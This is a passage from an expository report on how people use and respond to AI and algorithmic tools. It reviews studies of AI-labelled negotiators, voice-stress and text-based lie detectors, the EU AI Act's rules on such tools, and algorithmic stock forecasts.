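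In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 for players labelled human. They received smaller opening offers and were part of 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. Being left out of agreements accounted for 29% of the earnings gap, and the rest came from worse terms in the agreements that AI-labelled players joined. The gap was almost the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, although Godazgar and colleagues could not rule out a modest difference.

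Access to the delegate in the chip game raised individual earnings by about 16%, so a penalty of this size could cancel the benefit. The games differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, and an AI that makes better offers might win people over. A negotiator who reads a probability privately and writes every message personally may avoid the penalty, but Godazgar and colleagues did not test how people treat a human they know is using AI advice.

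## Voice stress analysis as a lie detector

A negotiator who could tell when someone was lying would have a large advantage, and since the early 1970s companies have sold devices that they say can help by analysing the speaker's voice. The two most tested products are the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), from the Florida company National Institute for Truth Verification, and Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), from the Israeli company Nemesysco. The main buyers have been police. *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) reports that CVSA's maker listed more than 1,400 American agencies as users.

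Neither product displays the probability that someone is lying. CVSA draws a chart of each answer, and an examiner decides whether the chart indicates deception. LVA shows several scores while the person is talking, including one for stress, and can also mark statements as deceptive. Researchers have mostly tested these devices by counting alerts, the answers that the device or its operator marked as deceptive. Anyone can use those counts to calculate how much an alert should change their estimate of the chance that the speaker is lying.

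### From voice to stress

A voice-based lie detector of this kind needs two inferences: from the voice to stress, and from stress to lying.

In 1971, the physiologist Lippold described tiny oscillations in muscles. CVSA's maker says that the muscles used in speech have these "microtremors" and that stress suppresses them. On a CVSA chart, a relaxed "no" should look like a triangle, and a stressed "no" like a flat-topped block. Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues doubt this theory in *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA*. They cite evidence against microtremors in the larynx and argue that any such tremors would be too weak to affect the sound of the voice.

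LVA's maker says that its product works differently, by applying "8000 mathematical algorithms" to "129 voice frequencies", and that it can recognise anxiety, mental effort, physical attraction and many other states. *Stress and Deception in Speech* (Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues, 2009) found these descriptions too vague to show even what kind of information LVA takes from the sound.

Lying seems to affect the voice slightly. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) cites a meta-analysis that links lying to vocal tension and higher pitch. But a real difference between averages can be of little use for judging a single answer. If lying raised vocal tension by a quarter of a standard deviation, a randomly chosen lie would sound tenser than a randomly chosen truth only 57% of the time.

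### From stress to lying

The second inference fails when a truthful person has a reason to be afraid, such as an innocent suspect who fears prison or an honest seller who fears losing the deal.

Suppose that software detects stress perfectly and that 80% of liars are stressed. In a relaxed conversation, perhaps only 10% of truthful speakers are stressed. Detecting stress then has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability of lying from 30% to 77%. Under accusation, perhaps 60% of truthful speakers are stressed, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.3 and the probability rises only from 30% to 36%. Even a perfect stress detector would therefore provide little evidence about honesty in an interrogation, where police most want to use one.

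CVSA examiners try to solve this problem by comparing answers. When police in Barling, Arkansas, questioned a suspect about cheques stolen from patients, the examiner told the suspect to lie when asked about ever having driven above the speed limit. In theory, a guilty person sounds more stressed when denying the theft than when telling this harmless lie, and an innocent person sounds less stressed. But an innocent person may also sound more stressed when denying the theft, knowing that this question could lead to an arrest.

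Liars can also stay calm. Harnsberger and colleagues mention personality disorders and drugs as possible reasons, and people who bluff for a living may be used to it.

### Laboratory tests

For *Effectiveness of Detection of Deception Examinations using the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer*, a study for the US Defense Department, Janniro and Cestaro (1996) staged a theft. They randomly assigned 55 people to take $100 from a metal box, hide it on themselves and lie about it. Another 54 people knew nothing about the theft. Four certified CVSA examiners from Florida police departments then questioned everyone.

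The examiners were right about 32 of the 55 thieves and 21 of the 54 innocent people, or 49% overall. Three certified examiners who had not taken part and did not know who was guilty also judged the charts, and they were right 49.8% of the time. They agreed with one another more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they were apparently seeing some of the same patterns, but those patterns were unrelated to guilt.

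The study came from the department's Polygraph Institute, which had a rival method to defend. However, CVSA supporters had approved the design and chosen the examiners, and an instructor from the company monitored the examinations. The company usually objects that such studies lack "jeopardy," meaning that volunteers in a staged theft have little to lose, so their lies may not cause enough stress to detect.

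Hollien, Harnsberger and their colleagues designed their recordings to meet this objection. They recruited people with strong views on subjects such as religion or gun control and had them argue the opposite while believing that their peers would see and hear them. In one condition, the speakers also expected electric shocks. In another, they expected shocks while saying things they believed, so that the researchers could separate stress from lying. The researchers measured pulse, skin response and reported anxiety, and kept only the 48 speakers whose stress had more than doubled.

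Two teams judged each device without knowing which recordings were which. One team consisted of university researchers trained by the maker, and the other consisted of experts supplied by the maker or its distributor.

| Device and team | Truthful, expecting shocks: flagged as stressed | Truthful and calm: flagged as stressed | Lying under high stress: flagged as lying | Truthful and calm: flagged as lying |
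|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA, university | 57% | 62% | 64% | 62% |
| CVSA, maker's experts | 61% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| LVA, university | 46% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| LVA, maker's experts | 56% | 65% | 52% | 40% |

(A CVSA examiner makes a single judgment for both stress and lying, so the second and fourth columns match for that device.)

Both devices failed at the first step, detecting stress from the voice. All four teams flagged calm speakers as stressed more often than they flagged speakers who were waiting for a shock. The LVA scale meant to measure emotional stress averaged 36 for unstressed speech and 34 for stressed speech.

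Across all seven comparisons that Harnsberger and colleagues made, LVA's hit rates were between 42% and 56%, and its false-positive rates were between 40% and 65%. To allow for the possibility that one team simply raised more alerts than another, they calculated

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell the cases apart. The researchers set 1 as the minimum for any useful sensitivity, and a detector at that level might flag 69% of lies and 31% of truths. The highest value for either device was about 0.3, and many values were below zero.

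Harnsberger and colleagues argue that mild laboratory stress does not explain LVA's poor results, because a device that needed stronger stress would not flag calm speakers, and LVA flagged about half of the calm, truthful recordings. Hollien and colleagues also tested CVSA on 56 short answers, in which the lies came from military trainees under interrogation in a survival course. The trainees faced punishment if caught, and their heart rates typically rose from about 50 to between 140 and 170 beats per minute. The three teams that judged the charts flagged 19% to 38% of the lies and 41% to 49% of the truthful answers. The sample was small, and some of the truthful answers came from university staff, but the results give no sign that higher stakes make CVSA more accurate.

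### Tests on arrestees and suspects

The National Research Council panel concluded in 2003 that the research offered "little or no scientific basis" for using voice analysers in place of the polygraph. The panel acknowledged that the analysers might do better when the stakes were high, but it had found no reports of their accuracy then.

Damphousse and colleagues tried to fill this gap with funding from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. In early 2006, they asked 319 recently arrested men in an Oklahoma jail whether they had used marijuana in the past 30 days or any of four other drugs in the past 72 hours. They tested some of the men with CVSA and the others with LVA, then compared the men's answers with urine tests.

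On average across the five drugs and both devices, the researchers' readings flagged 15% of deceptive answers and 8.5% of truthful ones. LVA's results for opiates and PCP were the only statistically significant ones for either device on its own, but they were based on too few liars to mean much. LVA detected one of the three people who lied about opiates and two of the five who lied about PCP.

On average, the devices classified 85% of all answers correctly, but never raising an alert would have scored even higher because most answers were truthful. In the combined CVSA results, for example, the researchers were right on 83% of answers, and they would have been right on 90% if they had assumed that everyone was truthful. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) gives an accuracy of about 50%, using a method that accounts for both error rates.

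The makers' own experts also judged the recordings.

| Who judged the recordings | Deceptive answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Likelihood ratio of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA, researchers | 16 of 81 | 78 of 763 | 1.9 |
| CVSA, maker's expert | 7 of 36 | 102 of 379 | 0.7 |
| LVA, researchers | 10 of 67 | 32 of 667 | 3.1 |
| LVA, maker's experts | 3 of 68 | 45 of 668 | 0.7 |

A ratio below 1 means alerts were more common for truthful answers than for deceptive ones, so the experts' alerts should have made a listener slightly less suspicious. The researchers' ratios look better, but the one for CVSA is doubtful because the results for individual drugs imply only seven correct alerts, not 16. CVSA's expert also declined to judge about half of the charts, mostly because the recordings were poor.

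LVA's American distributor objected to the test afterwards, saying that the questions had come too quickly and that answering in full sentences was unnatural and could create "a false impression of deception". But its own trainer had required conversational answers and approved the plan beforehand, writing "It should work!" In making this objection, the distributor also conceded that an awkward interview can make an honest person look like a liar. The distributor was more convincing when it wrote that the arrestees faced no real consequences for lying. The interviews were confidential, so the men were under less pressure than suspects in a police interrogation.

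Horvath, Mccloughan and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of Auditors' and Layered Voice Analysis LVA Operators' Judgments of Truth*, used recordings of real police questioning. Two LVA operators judged 74 suspects and correctly identified 48% of the truthful ones and 25% of the deceptive ones. Three interviewers who only listened to the recordings correctly identified 68% of the truthful suspects and 71% of the deceptive ones.

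Neuroskeptic, in *More Bad News For Voice "Lie Detection"*, a blog post for *Discover* magazine, points out that Horvath and colleagues used polygraph results to decide who had been lying, though the polygraph's own accuracy is disputed. But 18 of the suspects later confessed, which is stronger evidence that they had lied. The LVA operators caught 42% of them on average, and the listeners caught 70%. The sample is small, but it suggests that any success police have had with LVA may come from the interviewer's own judgment.

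### What an alert is worth

The jail study's average figures are more favourable to the devices than most of the other results. Taken at face value, they give a likelihood ratio of 15/8.5, or about 1.8, for an alert and 85/91.5, or about 0.93, for no alert.

Suppose a detective thinks there is a 30% chance that a suspect's answer is a lie. Among 1,000 such answers, 300 would be lies. The last column of the table shows what the detective would conclude after believing a salesperson who said that the device was right about 98% of both lies and truths. (Janniro and Cestaro report that CVSA's maker routinely claimed 97% to 100%.)

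| | Lies | Truths | Actual chance of a lie | Chance if the device were 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 60 | 43% | 95% |
| No alert | 255 | 640 | 28% | 1% |

After an alert, the detective should still think the answer is more likely to be true than false. The result can change a decision only if the detective's threshold for acting is a probability of lying between 28% and 43%. A detective who believes the sales claim will be almost certain that an alert means a lie, and will almost stop suspecting the 85% of liars who don't set one off. An opponent may benefit more from the second mistake, because a liar who passes the test becomes more credible than before.

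These results could not justify a display showing "90% lying". To raise a 30% suspicion to 90%, an alert would need a likelihood ratio of 21. A device that caught 15% of lies would have to flag only 0.7% of truths, instead of 8.5%. With a ratio of 1.8, a detective would have to be about 84% sure already for one alert to raise the estimate to 90%.

Repeating the question adds little information. If a suspect's voice triggers the device because the suspect is frightened, it will probably trigger it again on the next answer, so six alerts may be hardly stronger evidence of lying than one.

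### Does the threat of detection reduce lying?

A device that can't detect lies might still discourage them, because people answer more honestly when they believe the questioner can check. Psychologists call this the "bogus pipeline" effect. Damphousse and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing their results with a 2003 survey done in the same jail without a voice analyser. Both groups knew a urine test would follow. The table shows how many of those who tested positive had denied using the drug.

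| Tested positive for | Denied it, no analyser (2003) | Denied it, analyser in use (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Any drug | 40% | 14% |
| Marijuana | 33% | 11% |
| Cocaine | 52% | 46% |
| Methamphetamine | 62% | 40% |
| PCP | 100% | 56% |

The overall drop is large and statistically significant, but the first row overstates how honest the men became. It counts as liars only those who denied all drug use, so a man who admitted using marijuana but hid his cocaine use counts as honest. Lying about marijuana fell by two-thirds, but lying about cocaine fell by only about a tenth. The device may deter lying best when people have little to lose by telling the truth.

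The comparison also can't show that the analyser caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign people to be questioned with or without it, and the two groups were arrested more than two years apart. The earlier interviews lasted 20 minutes instead of five, covered more subjects and took place in a hallway, while the later ones took place in a room with guards standing in the doorway. Damphousse and colleagues think these differences should have made the earlier group more honest, if anything, which is plausible but untested. A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups: one with a working analyser, one with a fake that displays random results, and one with no device.

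If deterrence is the only benefit, a fake device should work just as well and be cheaper. Agencies were paying about $11,500 for CVSA equipment and training, and up to $20,000 for LVA. But deterrence depends on people believing the device works, and the National Institute of Justice warns that the effect may fade as more people learn how inaccurate the devices are. By 2007, websites were selling manuals on how to beat voice analysis for $35 to $80.

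Deterring people from lying can make the device's alerts less reliable. If fear of the device cut the share of answers that were lies from 30% to 15%, an answer that triggered an alert would have only a 24% chance of being a lie.

Many police success stories are about confessions. An officer tells a suspect that the computer has caught them lying, and the suspect gives in. This can work whatever the device has measured, on innocent suspects as well as guilty ones. Damphousse and colleagues describe cases in which suspects apparently confessed to crimes they had not committed because they believed the software and reasoned that they must have forgotten. Confessions are also poor evidence that the device is accurate, because police count a confession after an alert as a success but may attribute a continued denial to the suspect's stubbornness.

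### Machine-learning detectors

Newer systems learn from recordings of lies and truths, so they don't depend on a theory about microtremors or stress. But they can learn features that happen to separate lies from truths in one set of recordings and don't in others. Some studies have used recordings of real trials. *GenLie* (2026), a paper on a new lie detection network, cites one of these studies.

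Trial recordings are valuable because the stakes are high, but a detector could score well on them just by learning to recognise particular people. If a witness who lied appears in both the training and test clips, software can get the test clips right by identifying the witness. It would then fail with a stranger. To rule this out, researchers have to keep every speaker in the test out of the training data, and preferably test on recordings from a different place as well.

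Tests of general-purpose AI have been discouraging. In one experiment described by Michigan State University (2025), AI correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, because it judged most people to be lying. An alert from it would raise a 30% suspicion of lying to only 31% (a likelihood ratio of 85.8/80.5, or 1.07). When it judged statements people made about their friends, outside an interrogation, it leaned towards believing them. Its verdict therefore depended partly on the type of conversation, which gives a negotiator no information about the speaker.

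These experiments do not show how well a voice-only detector would work on new speakers who have something real to lose. The jail study is a good model for testing this, because urine samples showed who had lied without relying on a polygraph or a confession. A modern version could use commercial negotiations in which documents later show whether the seller had a rival bid. It should also include sellers who have had time to practise against the software.

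### Legal restrictions

Some of the legal limits on voice analysers in the United States came from competition with the polygraph. Damphousse and colleagues report that polygraph associations persuaded legislatures in states including Kansas, Texas and Virginia to let only trained polygraph examiners use machines to detect lies, which effectively outlawed voice analysers there. The Defense Department barred the military from using CVSA for lack of evidence that it worked.

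The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk when police, migration or border authorities use them. The Act does not ban these tools, but they must meet requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. A device that only draws a chart by fixed rules may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

The Act has a separate category for emotion recognition, which covers AI that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as their voices. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It generally treats other emotion recognition as high-risk, which would probably include software that tells a sales representative how a buyer is feeling.

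The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the high-risk requirements to start applying to these systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people they use it on, except in some police work. It set the same August 2026 date for this duty. A buyer who receives such a notice may become more honest or may practise sounding calm.

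## Lie scores computed from text and how people respond to them

Other software looks for lies only in the words of a written message or transcript. These detectors usually beat chance in tests, which unaided people usually fail to do. The software could therefore help people a good deal, but only if they act on its results.

### When people can ask for a verdict

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had 986 people write one true and one false account of their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus for lying convincingly. They used 1,536 of these statements to train and test a classifier. It classified 67% of the statements correctly. It caught 81% of the lies but also labelled 47% of the true statements as lies.

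Another 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned a £0.50 bonus if they were right. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 510. One group had no detector, and one always saw the detector's verdict. People in the other two groups could pay £0.05 to request the verdict, but in one of those groups the software withheld it and refunded the money.

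| | Accused the writer | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 19% | 46% |
| Verdict withheld from those who asked | 23% | 48% |
| Verdict available for £0.05 | 32% | 51% |
| Verdict always shown | 30% | 56% |
| Detector alone | 64% | 67% |

When the verdict was for sale, 31% of people bought it. Buyers followed 94% of the "true" verdicts and 85% of the "lie" verdicts. Of the buyers, 58% accused the writer of lying, compared with 20% of those who didn't buy. People who were shown the verdict without asking for it followed 87% of the "true" verdicts but only 40% of the "lie" verdicts.

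The same third of people may follow accusations whether or not they have to buy the verdict. This explanation fits the figures and is simpler than supposing that paying for a verdict makes people take it more seriously. Suppose that in the group that always saw the verdict, 31% behaved like buyers and the rest accused 20% of writers whatever the verdict. The group would then accuse after 40% of "lie" verdicts and 15% of "true" ones. The actual figures were 40% and 13%.

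The price may have discouraged some people from buying. For someone guessing at random, a 67% accurate verdict is worth about 8p, or 3p after the fee. Someone who expects to be right 60% of the time unaided would lose money by buying. People were more likely to buy if they thought the detector was better than they were, or better than the average person.

### Why people rarely accuse

According to Levine's truth-default theory, people assume that what they hear is true until something makes them suspicious. That assumption is usually right in everyday life, where most statements are honest. But the people in this experiment knew that half the statements were lies, and without a detector they still accused only 19% of the writers.

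Von Schenk and colleagues point out that a false accusation harms the accused and can also harm the accuser, who is held responsible for it. People who can't tell lies from truths therefore have a good reason not to accuse anyone. In this experiment, believing every writer would also have been as accurate as guessing, at 50%, and would never have cost an honest writer the bonus.

A detector makes it easier to accuse someone if it improves the accuser's chance of being right, and it also gives the accuser something else to blame if the accusation is false. The experiment can't fully separate these effects. How accurate people thought the detector was, compared with themselves, predicted whether they bought a verdict, but how guilty they would feel about a false accusation did not. This suggests that avoiding blame was not the only motive.

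Ignoring a "lie" verdict can even be reasonable. With half the statements false, 63% of those the detector labeled as lies were in fact lies. By the earlier rule for deciding when to act, someone who thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed lie should accuse only when the probability of a lie is above 67%.

### Free to overrule

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) tested a graded score instead of a verdict. They trained a classifier on true and false descriptions of people's plans for the coming week. Then 586 people rated such descriptions on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). The slider started in the middle for some participants and at the classifier's estimate for others, who could move it either freely or by no more than ten points.

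| | Correct overall | Lies caught | Truths recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

When people could move the slider freely, their adjustments lowered accuracy from the classifier's level to chance. Their final judgments matched the classifier's 47% of the time, the same rate as for people who never saw its estimate. This measure showed no anchoring, even though starting the slider at the classifier's number is close to a textbook way of producing it.

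Limiting people's adjustments to ten points prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but people still didn't improve on the classifier, even when its rating was near 50%. On the 180 statements that it rated between 40% and 60%, the classifier was right 62% of the time, compared with 59% for people limited to ten points and 55% for those free to overrule it.

Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would spot implausible details, such as a plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. But the judges were reading about strangers' plans and often had no way to tell what was unusual. A buyer who knows the market has a better chance of noticing that a seller's story doesn't make sense.

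### Do confident accusations put people off?

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) varied the accuracy and confidence of a fictitious AI lie detector. Their 373 participants read accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, whose writers might have lied to get more insurance money. With each account, participants saw the AI's score, from −50 (very confident that it was a lie) to +50 (very confident that it was true), and then gave their own on the same scale. The researchers told participants that the AI was 54% or 89% accurate and made its scores correct at about that rate.

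The table shows how far people's average scores were from the AI's.

| | AI scored it a lie | AI scored it true |
|---|---|---|
| 54% accurate | 22 points towards "true" | 8 points towards "lie" |
| 89% accurate | 17 points towards "true" | 3 points towards "lie" |

People's scores were closer to those of the more accurate AI. But the more confident the AI was, the more their scores differed from its scores, especially when it scored an account as a lie. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people are averse to confident accusations.

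That conclusion may be too strong, because someone who goes only part of the way towards every score will end up furthest from the extreme ones. For the 89% accurate AI, a simple rule reproduces both averages in the table:

person's score = 0.6 × AI's score + 7

With this rule, an AI score of −5 leads to an answer of +4, which is 9 points away. An AI score of −45 leads to −20, which is 25 points away. The gap grows even though the person becomes much more suspicious as the AI becomes more confident. Replacing 0.6 with 0.4 reproduces the averages for the less accurate AI. The extra seven points, which are the same in both groups, are a general lean towards believing people. To show that confidence itself puts people off, the study would have to find that people give extreme scores proportionally less weight than moderate ones.

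The researchers also assigned the AI's confidence at random, so a score of −45 was no more likely to be right than −5. The scores were therefore not calibrated probabilities, although the scale resembled a probability scale. Someone who read −5 as "55% likely to be a lie" and −45 as "95% likely" would have been far too cautious about the first score from the 89% accurate AI and far too sure of the second from the 54% accurate one. The best policy was to ignore the size of the score and use only its sign and the AI's stated accuracy.

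Loconte and colleagues also compared two AIs' lie scores with the same scores after people had adjusted them. They measured how well the scores separated true accounts from lies, on a scale where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more accurate AI reached 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its scores. The less accurate one reached 0.54 alone and 0.57 after adjustment, a difference that was not statistically significant. People therefore judged more accurately when they saw the better AI's scores, but less accurately than that AI did alone.

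### What the experiments have in common

In all three experiments, people discounted accusations they had not asked for. The high agreement in von Schenk and colleagues' study came only from people who had chosen to buy a verdict. The form of the answer also matters, because a binary choice forces people to accept or reject an accusation, while a slider lets them move an AI's score of −45 to −20 and still call the statement a lie.

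The cost to the accused can't fully explain the reluctance. An accusation cost the writer money only in the study by von Schenk and colleagues, but people in the other experiments also leaned towards believing the writer.

Overconfidence is part of the explanation. When Loconte and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with the AI, even those with the 89% accurate AI rated themselves slightly better on average. People who rated themselves more highly moved further from the AI's scores (a correlation of 0.34).

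Timing may matter as well. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants promise to share a prize averaging more than £13,000 and then secretly choose to split or steal it. An algorithm that used contestants' faces, voices, words and personal details correctly predicted 66% of their choices, while viewers correctly predicted 54%. The researchers flagged a few clips in which the algorithm rated stealing very likely or very unlikely.

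Without flags, viewers put the chance of stealing only 6 points higher in the "very likely" clips than in the "very unlikely" ones. The difference rose to 38 points when they saw the flag before the clip, but only to 16 when they saw it afterwards. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think this helps explain why people overruled the classifier in the study by Kleinberg and Verschuere, where participants saw its estimate after reading the statement. A live lie score has the same disadvantage, because software can't score a claim until the speaker has made it.

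### New topics

A detector must work on conversations unlike its training data to be useful in a negotiation. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 text-based models and found an average accuracy of 74% when half the statements were lies. Models tested on a different dataset than they were trained on were about five percentage points less accurate. Some did far worse. For example, detectors trained on dishonest opinions have performed no better than chance when tested on false statements about people's plans.

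Large language models did slightly worse than simpler statistical methods, although researchers had mostly prompted the language models rather than training them for the task. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the analysis does not cover the newest models.

Like the detectors trained on trial recordings, text detectors can learn clues unrelated to lying. In a widely used set of hotel reviews, the genuine ones came from a travel website and the fake ones from paid online workers. Software can tell them apart by learning how each group writes, or by learning signs that the writer has seen the hotel. Only 12% of the reports in the meta-analysis used statements whose truth the researchers could clearly verify.

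Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove such clues. They asked people to argue for a statement and counted the argument as deceptive if the writer did not believe the statement, whether or not it was true. Models that did well on older datasets performed close to chance on these arguments. Language models labelled most of them truthful, partly because they treated factual accuracy as a sign of honesty. This is worrying for negotiators because a seller who insists that a delivery date is realistic without believing it is lying in much the same way.

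### Liars who know about the detector

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a liar can see the score. Their classifier was 78% accurate at separating true stories from invented ones. They chose stories it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, then asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to rewrite them to reverse the classification without changing the meaning. After each attempt, the person or model received the new score and could try again, up to ten times.

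People made 53% of the invented stories pass as true, and Llama made 91% pass. People made 52% of the true stories look false, but Llama managed only 4%. When the researchers asked Llama simply to paraphrase the invented stories, without mentioning lying, 35% passed as true after one attempt. A liar might therefore escape detection by accident, for instance because a translation tool reworded the message.

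The table shows how a "lie" verdict would change a negotiator's 30% suspicion. The last three rows are rough estimates based on the assumptions that the classifier tested by Pfründer and colleagues is equally accurate on lies and truths, that only liars reword their messages, and that rewording works equally well on every lie the classifier would otherwise have caught.

| Detector | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Chance of a lie after a flag |
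|---|---|---|---|
| Von Schenk and colleagues | 81% | 47% | 42% |
| Kleinberg and Verschuere | 76% | 40% | 45% |
| Pfründer and colleagues, original wording | 78% | 22% | 60% |
| The same, liars paraphrase | 50% | 22% | 50% |
| The same, liars use Llama and see the score | 7% | 22% | 12% |

In the last row, a flag is evidence of honesty, because nearly all the liars have learned to avoid it. The maker could recover some accuracy by changing the threshold for a "lie" verdict, since Llama's reworded lies still tended to score as less truthful than its reworded truths. But the maker would first have to find out that people were rewording their messages. Rewording is easiest by email or chat, where a seller can run every message through a language model, but a seller can also prepare the important claims before a call.

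### A "lie" score during a negotiation

Suppose a seller tells a negotiator that another buyer has made a higher offer, and the negotiator thinks there is a 30% chance that this is a lie. If software with the error rates reported by von Schenk and colleagues flags the claim as a lie, the chance rises to 42%. If the software labels the claim true, the chance falls to 13%.

If an accusation gains 20 when it is right and loses 80 when it is wrong, the negotiator should make it only when the probability that the seller is lying is above 80%, which a single flag can't justify. If asking to see the offer in writing saves 45 when the seller is lying and loses 5 in delay and goodwill when the seller is honest, it is worthwhile above 10%, so the negotiator should ask regardless of what the software displays. The verdict can change only decisions with a threshold between 13% and 42%, such as whether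 to pay for an expensive audit.

Live scoring also produces many false alarms. At a 47% false-positive rate, an honest seller who makes ten claims will trigger about five false flags, and a negotiator who remembers only the worst score will distrust almost everyone. The rate could be higher in conversation, because the researchers trained this classifier on written statements of at least 150 characters, and a spoken claim may be only a few words long.

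Participants in the experiments mostly ignored a lie detector's accusations when they had not requested them, but those who bought its verdicts followed 85% of the "lie" verdicts. A negotiator who has chosen to use a lie detector may behave more like the second group. Following the verdicts was a sensible way to earn the bonus when half the statements were lies, but if only 30% of a seller's claims are lies, most of the resulting accusations would be false.

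## Price forecasts and pricing advice in market experiments

Software can forecast share prices or recommend what a firm should charge. Other people in the market may be using the same software, and their reactions can make a forecast wrong or a recommendation profitable. Experiments in which people forecast alone exclude those reactions, so they show how people value and use the advice itself.

### Paying for a stock forecast

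Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, measured how much people would pay for stock forecasts and how far they followed them. In their first experiment, 311 students in Osaka saw 12-month stock price charts for unnamed American companies and forecast each price 30 days ahead. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error deducted one point.

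After ten charts, the students could buy forecasts for the same charts and revise their answers. The researchers offered each student only one source: a machine-learning algorithm, the average forecast of 198 certified analysts, or the average forecast of 233 other students.

Each student stated the most they would pay per forecast, from 0 to 10 points. For every chart, the computer then drew a random price between 0.1 and 10. If the price was no higher than the student's maximum, the student bought the forecast at that price. Under this rule, students do best by stating what they think a forecast is worth, because the stated maximum affects whether they buy but not what they pay. A student who thinks a forecast is worth 3 points but states 5 may have to buy it for 4.

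| Source | Average maximum price | Weight of advice | Points gained after buying | Gain minus price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | about 0.8 | 0.07 | −3.08 |
| Certified analysts | 4.21 | about 0.8 | 0.94 | −2.17 |
| Other students | 3.02 | 0.57 | 1.21 | −1.43 |

(The weights leave out the roughly 10% of cases in which students moved away from the advice or past it.)

Students offered more for the algorithm's forecasts than for those of the other two sources, although the algorithm was the least accurate. The difference between the algorithm and the analysts narrowly missed statistical significance. Students who bought an algorithmic forecast gave up an average of about 3.1 points for it, but it improved their score by less than a tenth of a point. On charts where students in the same group did not get the forecast, their scores rose by half a point anyway.

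No source of forecasts could have helped much, because a share price's movement over a month depends mainly on news that nobody has yet. Forecasters therefore share most of their error, and replacing one forecast with another barely reduces it. Even the certified analysts forecast only about as accurately as the students.

Hanaki and colleagues ran a second experiment in February 2026 to see whether better feedback would stop people from overpaying for advice. In it, 201 people judged 20 charts and stated a new maximum price for the advice on each one. After every chart, they saw how accurate the advice had been, even if they had not bought it, and what buying it had gained or cost them.

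People lowered their offers for the algorithm's advice by only about 0.04 points per round, and they continued to lose money on their purchases. They offered more after the advice had improved their forecasts, but took little account of whether the improvement had been worth the price. Their own forecasts also got better, so the advice helped less. In the last ten rounds, the gain from the algorithm's forecasts was indistinguishable from zero.

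The preference for the algorithm did not reappear. People offered to pay similar amounts for the algorithm's and the analysts' forecasts, and they gave the analysts' forecasts more weight (0.71 to 0.77, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the algorithm's). There is therefore stronger evidence that people overpay for forecasts than that they pay extra for algorithms.

### American investors and AI forecasts

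In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) found less enthusiasm for AI in four experiments with 3,600 Americans. In the largest, 1,800 people with investing experience said what return they expected from the S&P 500 share index over the next year. Their average answer was 8.3%. They then read a forecast of 5% and gave a new estimate. The forecast's wording differed only in the source it named: analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, the same analysts using AI, or an AI model alone.

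When the forecast came from the analysts, people moved their estimates about half the distance towards it, so someone who had expected 9% would end up near 7%. They moved less when the analysts used AI. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) ranks human analysts as most believed, analysts using AI second and AI alone last. That ranking fits people's ratings of how credible the forecasts were, but in their return estimates, the clearest drop in how far they moved was for analysts using AI.

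In the comparison with AI alone, the AI forecast did not carry Goldman Sachs's name, so people may have found it less credible because it lacked the bank's reputation, not because it lacked human analysts. The comparison between analysts with and without AI avoids this problem, but the difference in credibility there was only borderline.

In another of the experiments, all the forecasts came from AI. People responded more to the forecasts when they were told that the AI used ordinary least squares, a basic method of fitting a line to data. Mentioning deep learning had no such effect, although Stradi and Verdickt cite research in which deep learning predicts returns better.

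### Judging a forecaster by its record

*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) tested how people react to a source's past successes. The 900 participants, recruited online, saw 24 records, each a series of eight successes and failures. Everyone saw the same records, but some believed they showed an AI's stock predictions, others a person's, and others rolls of a die against a fixed but unknown threshold. After each record, participants said whether they would count on the next result being a success.

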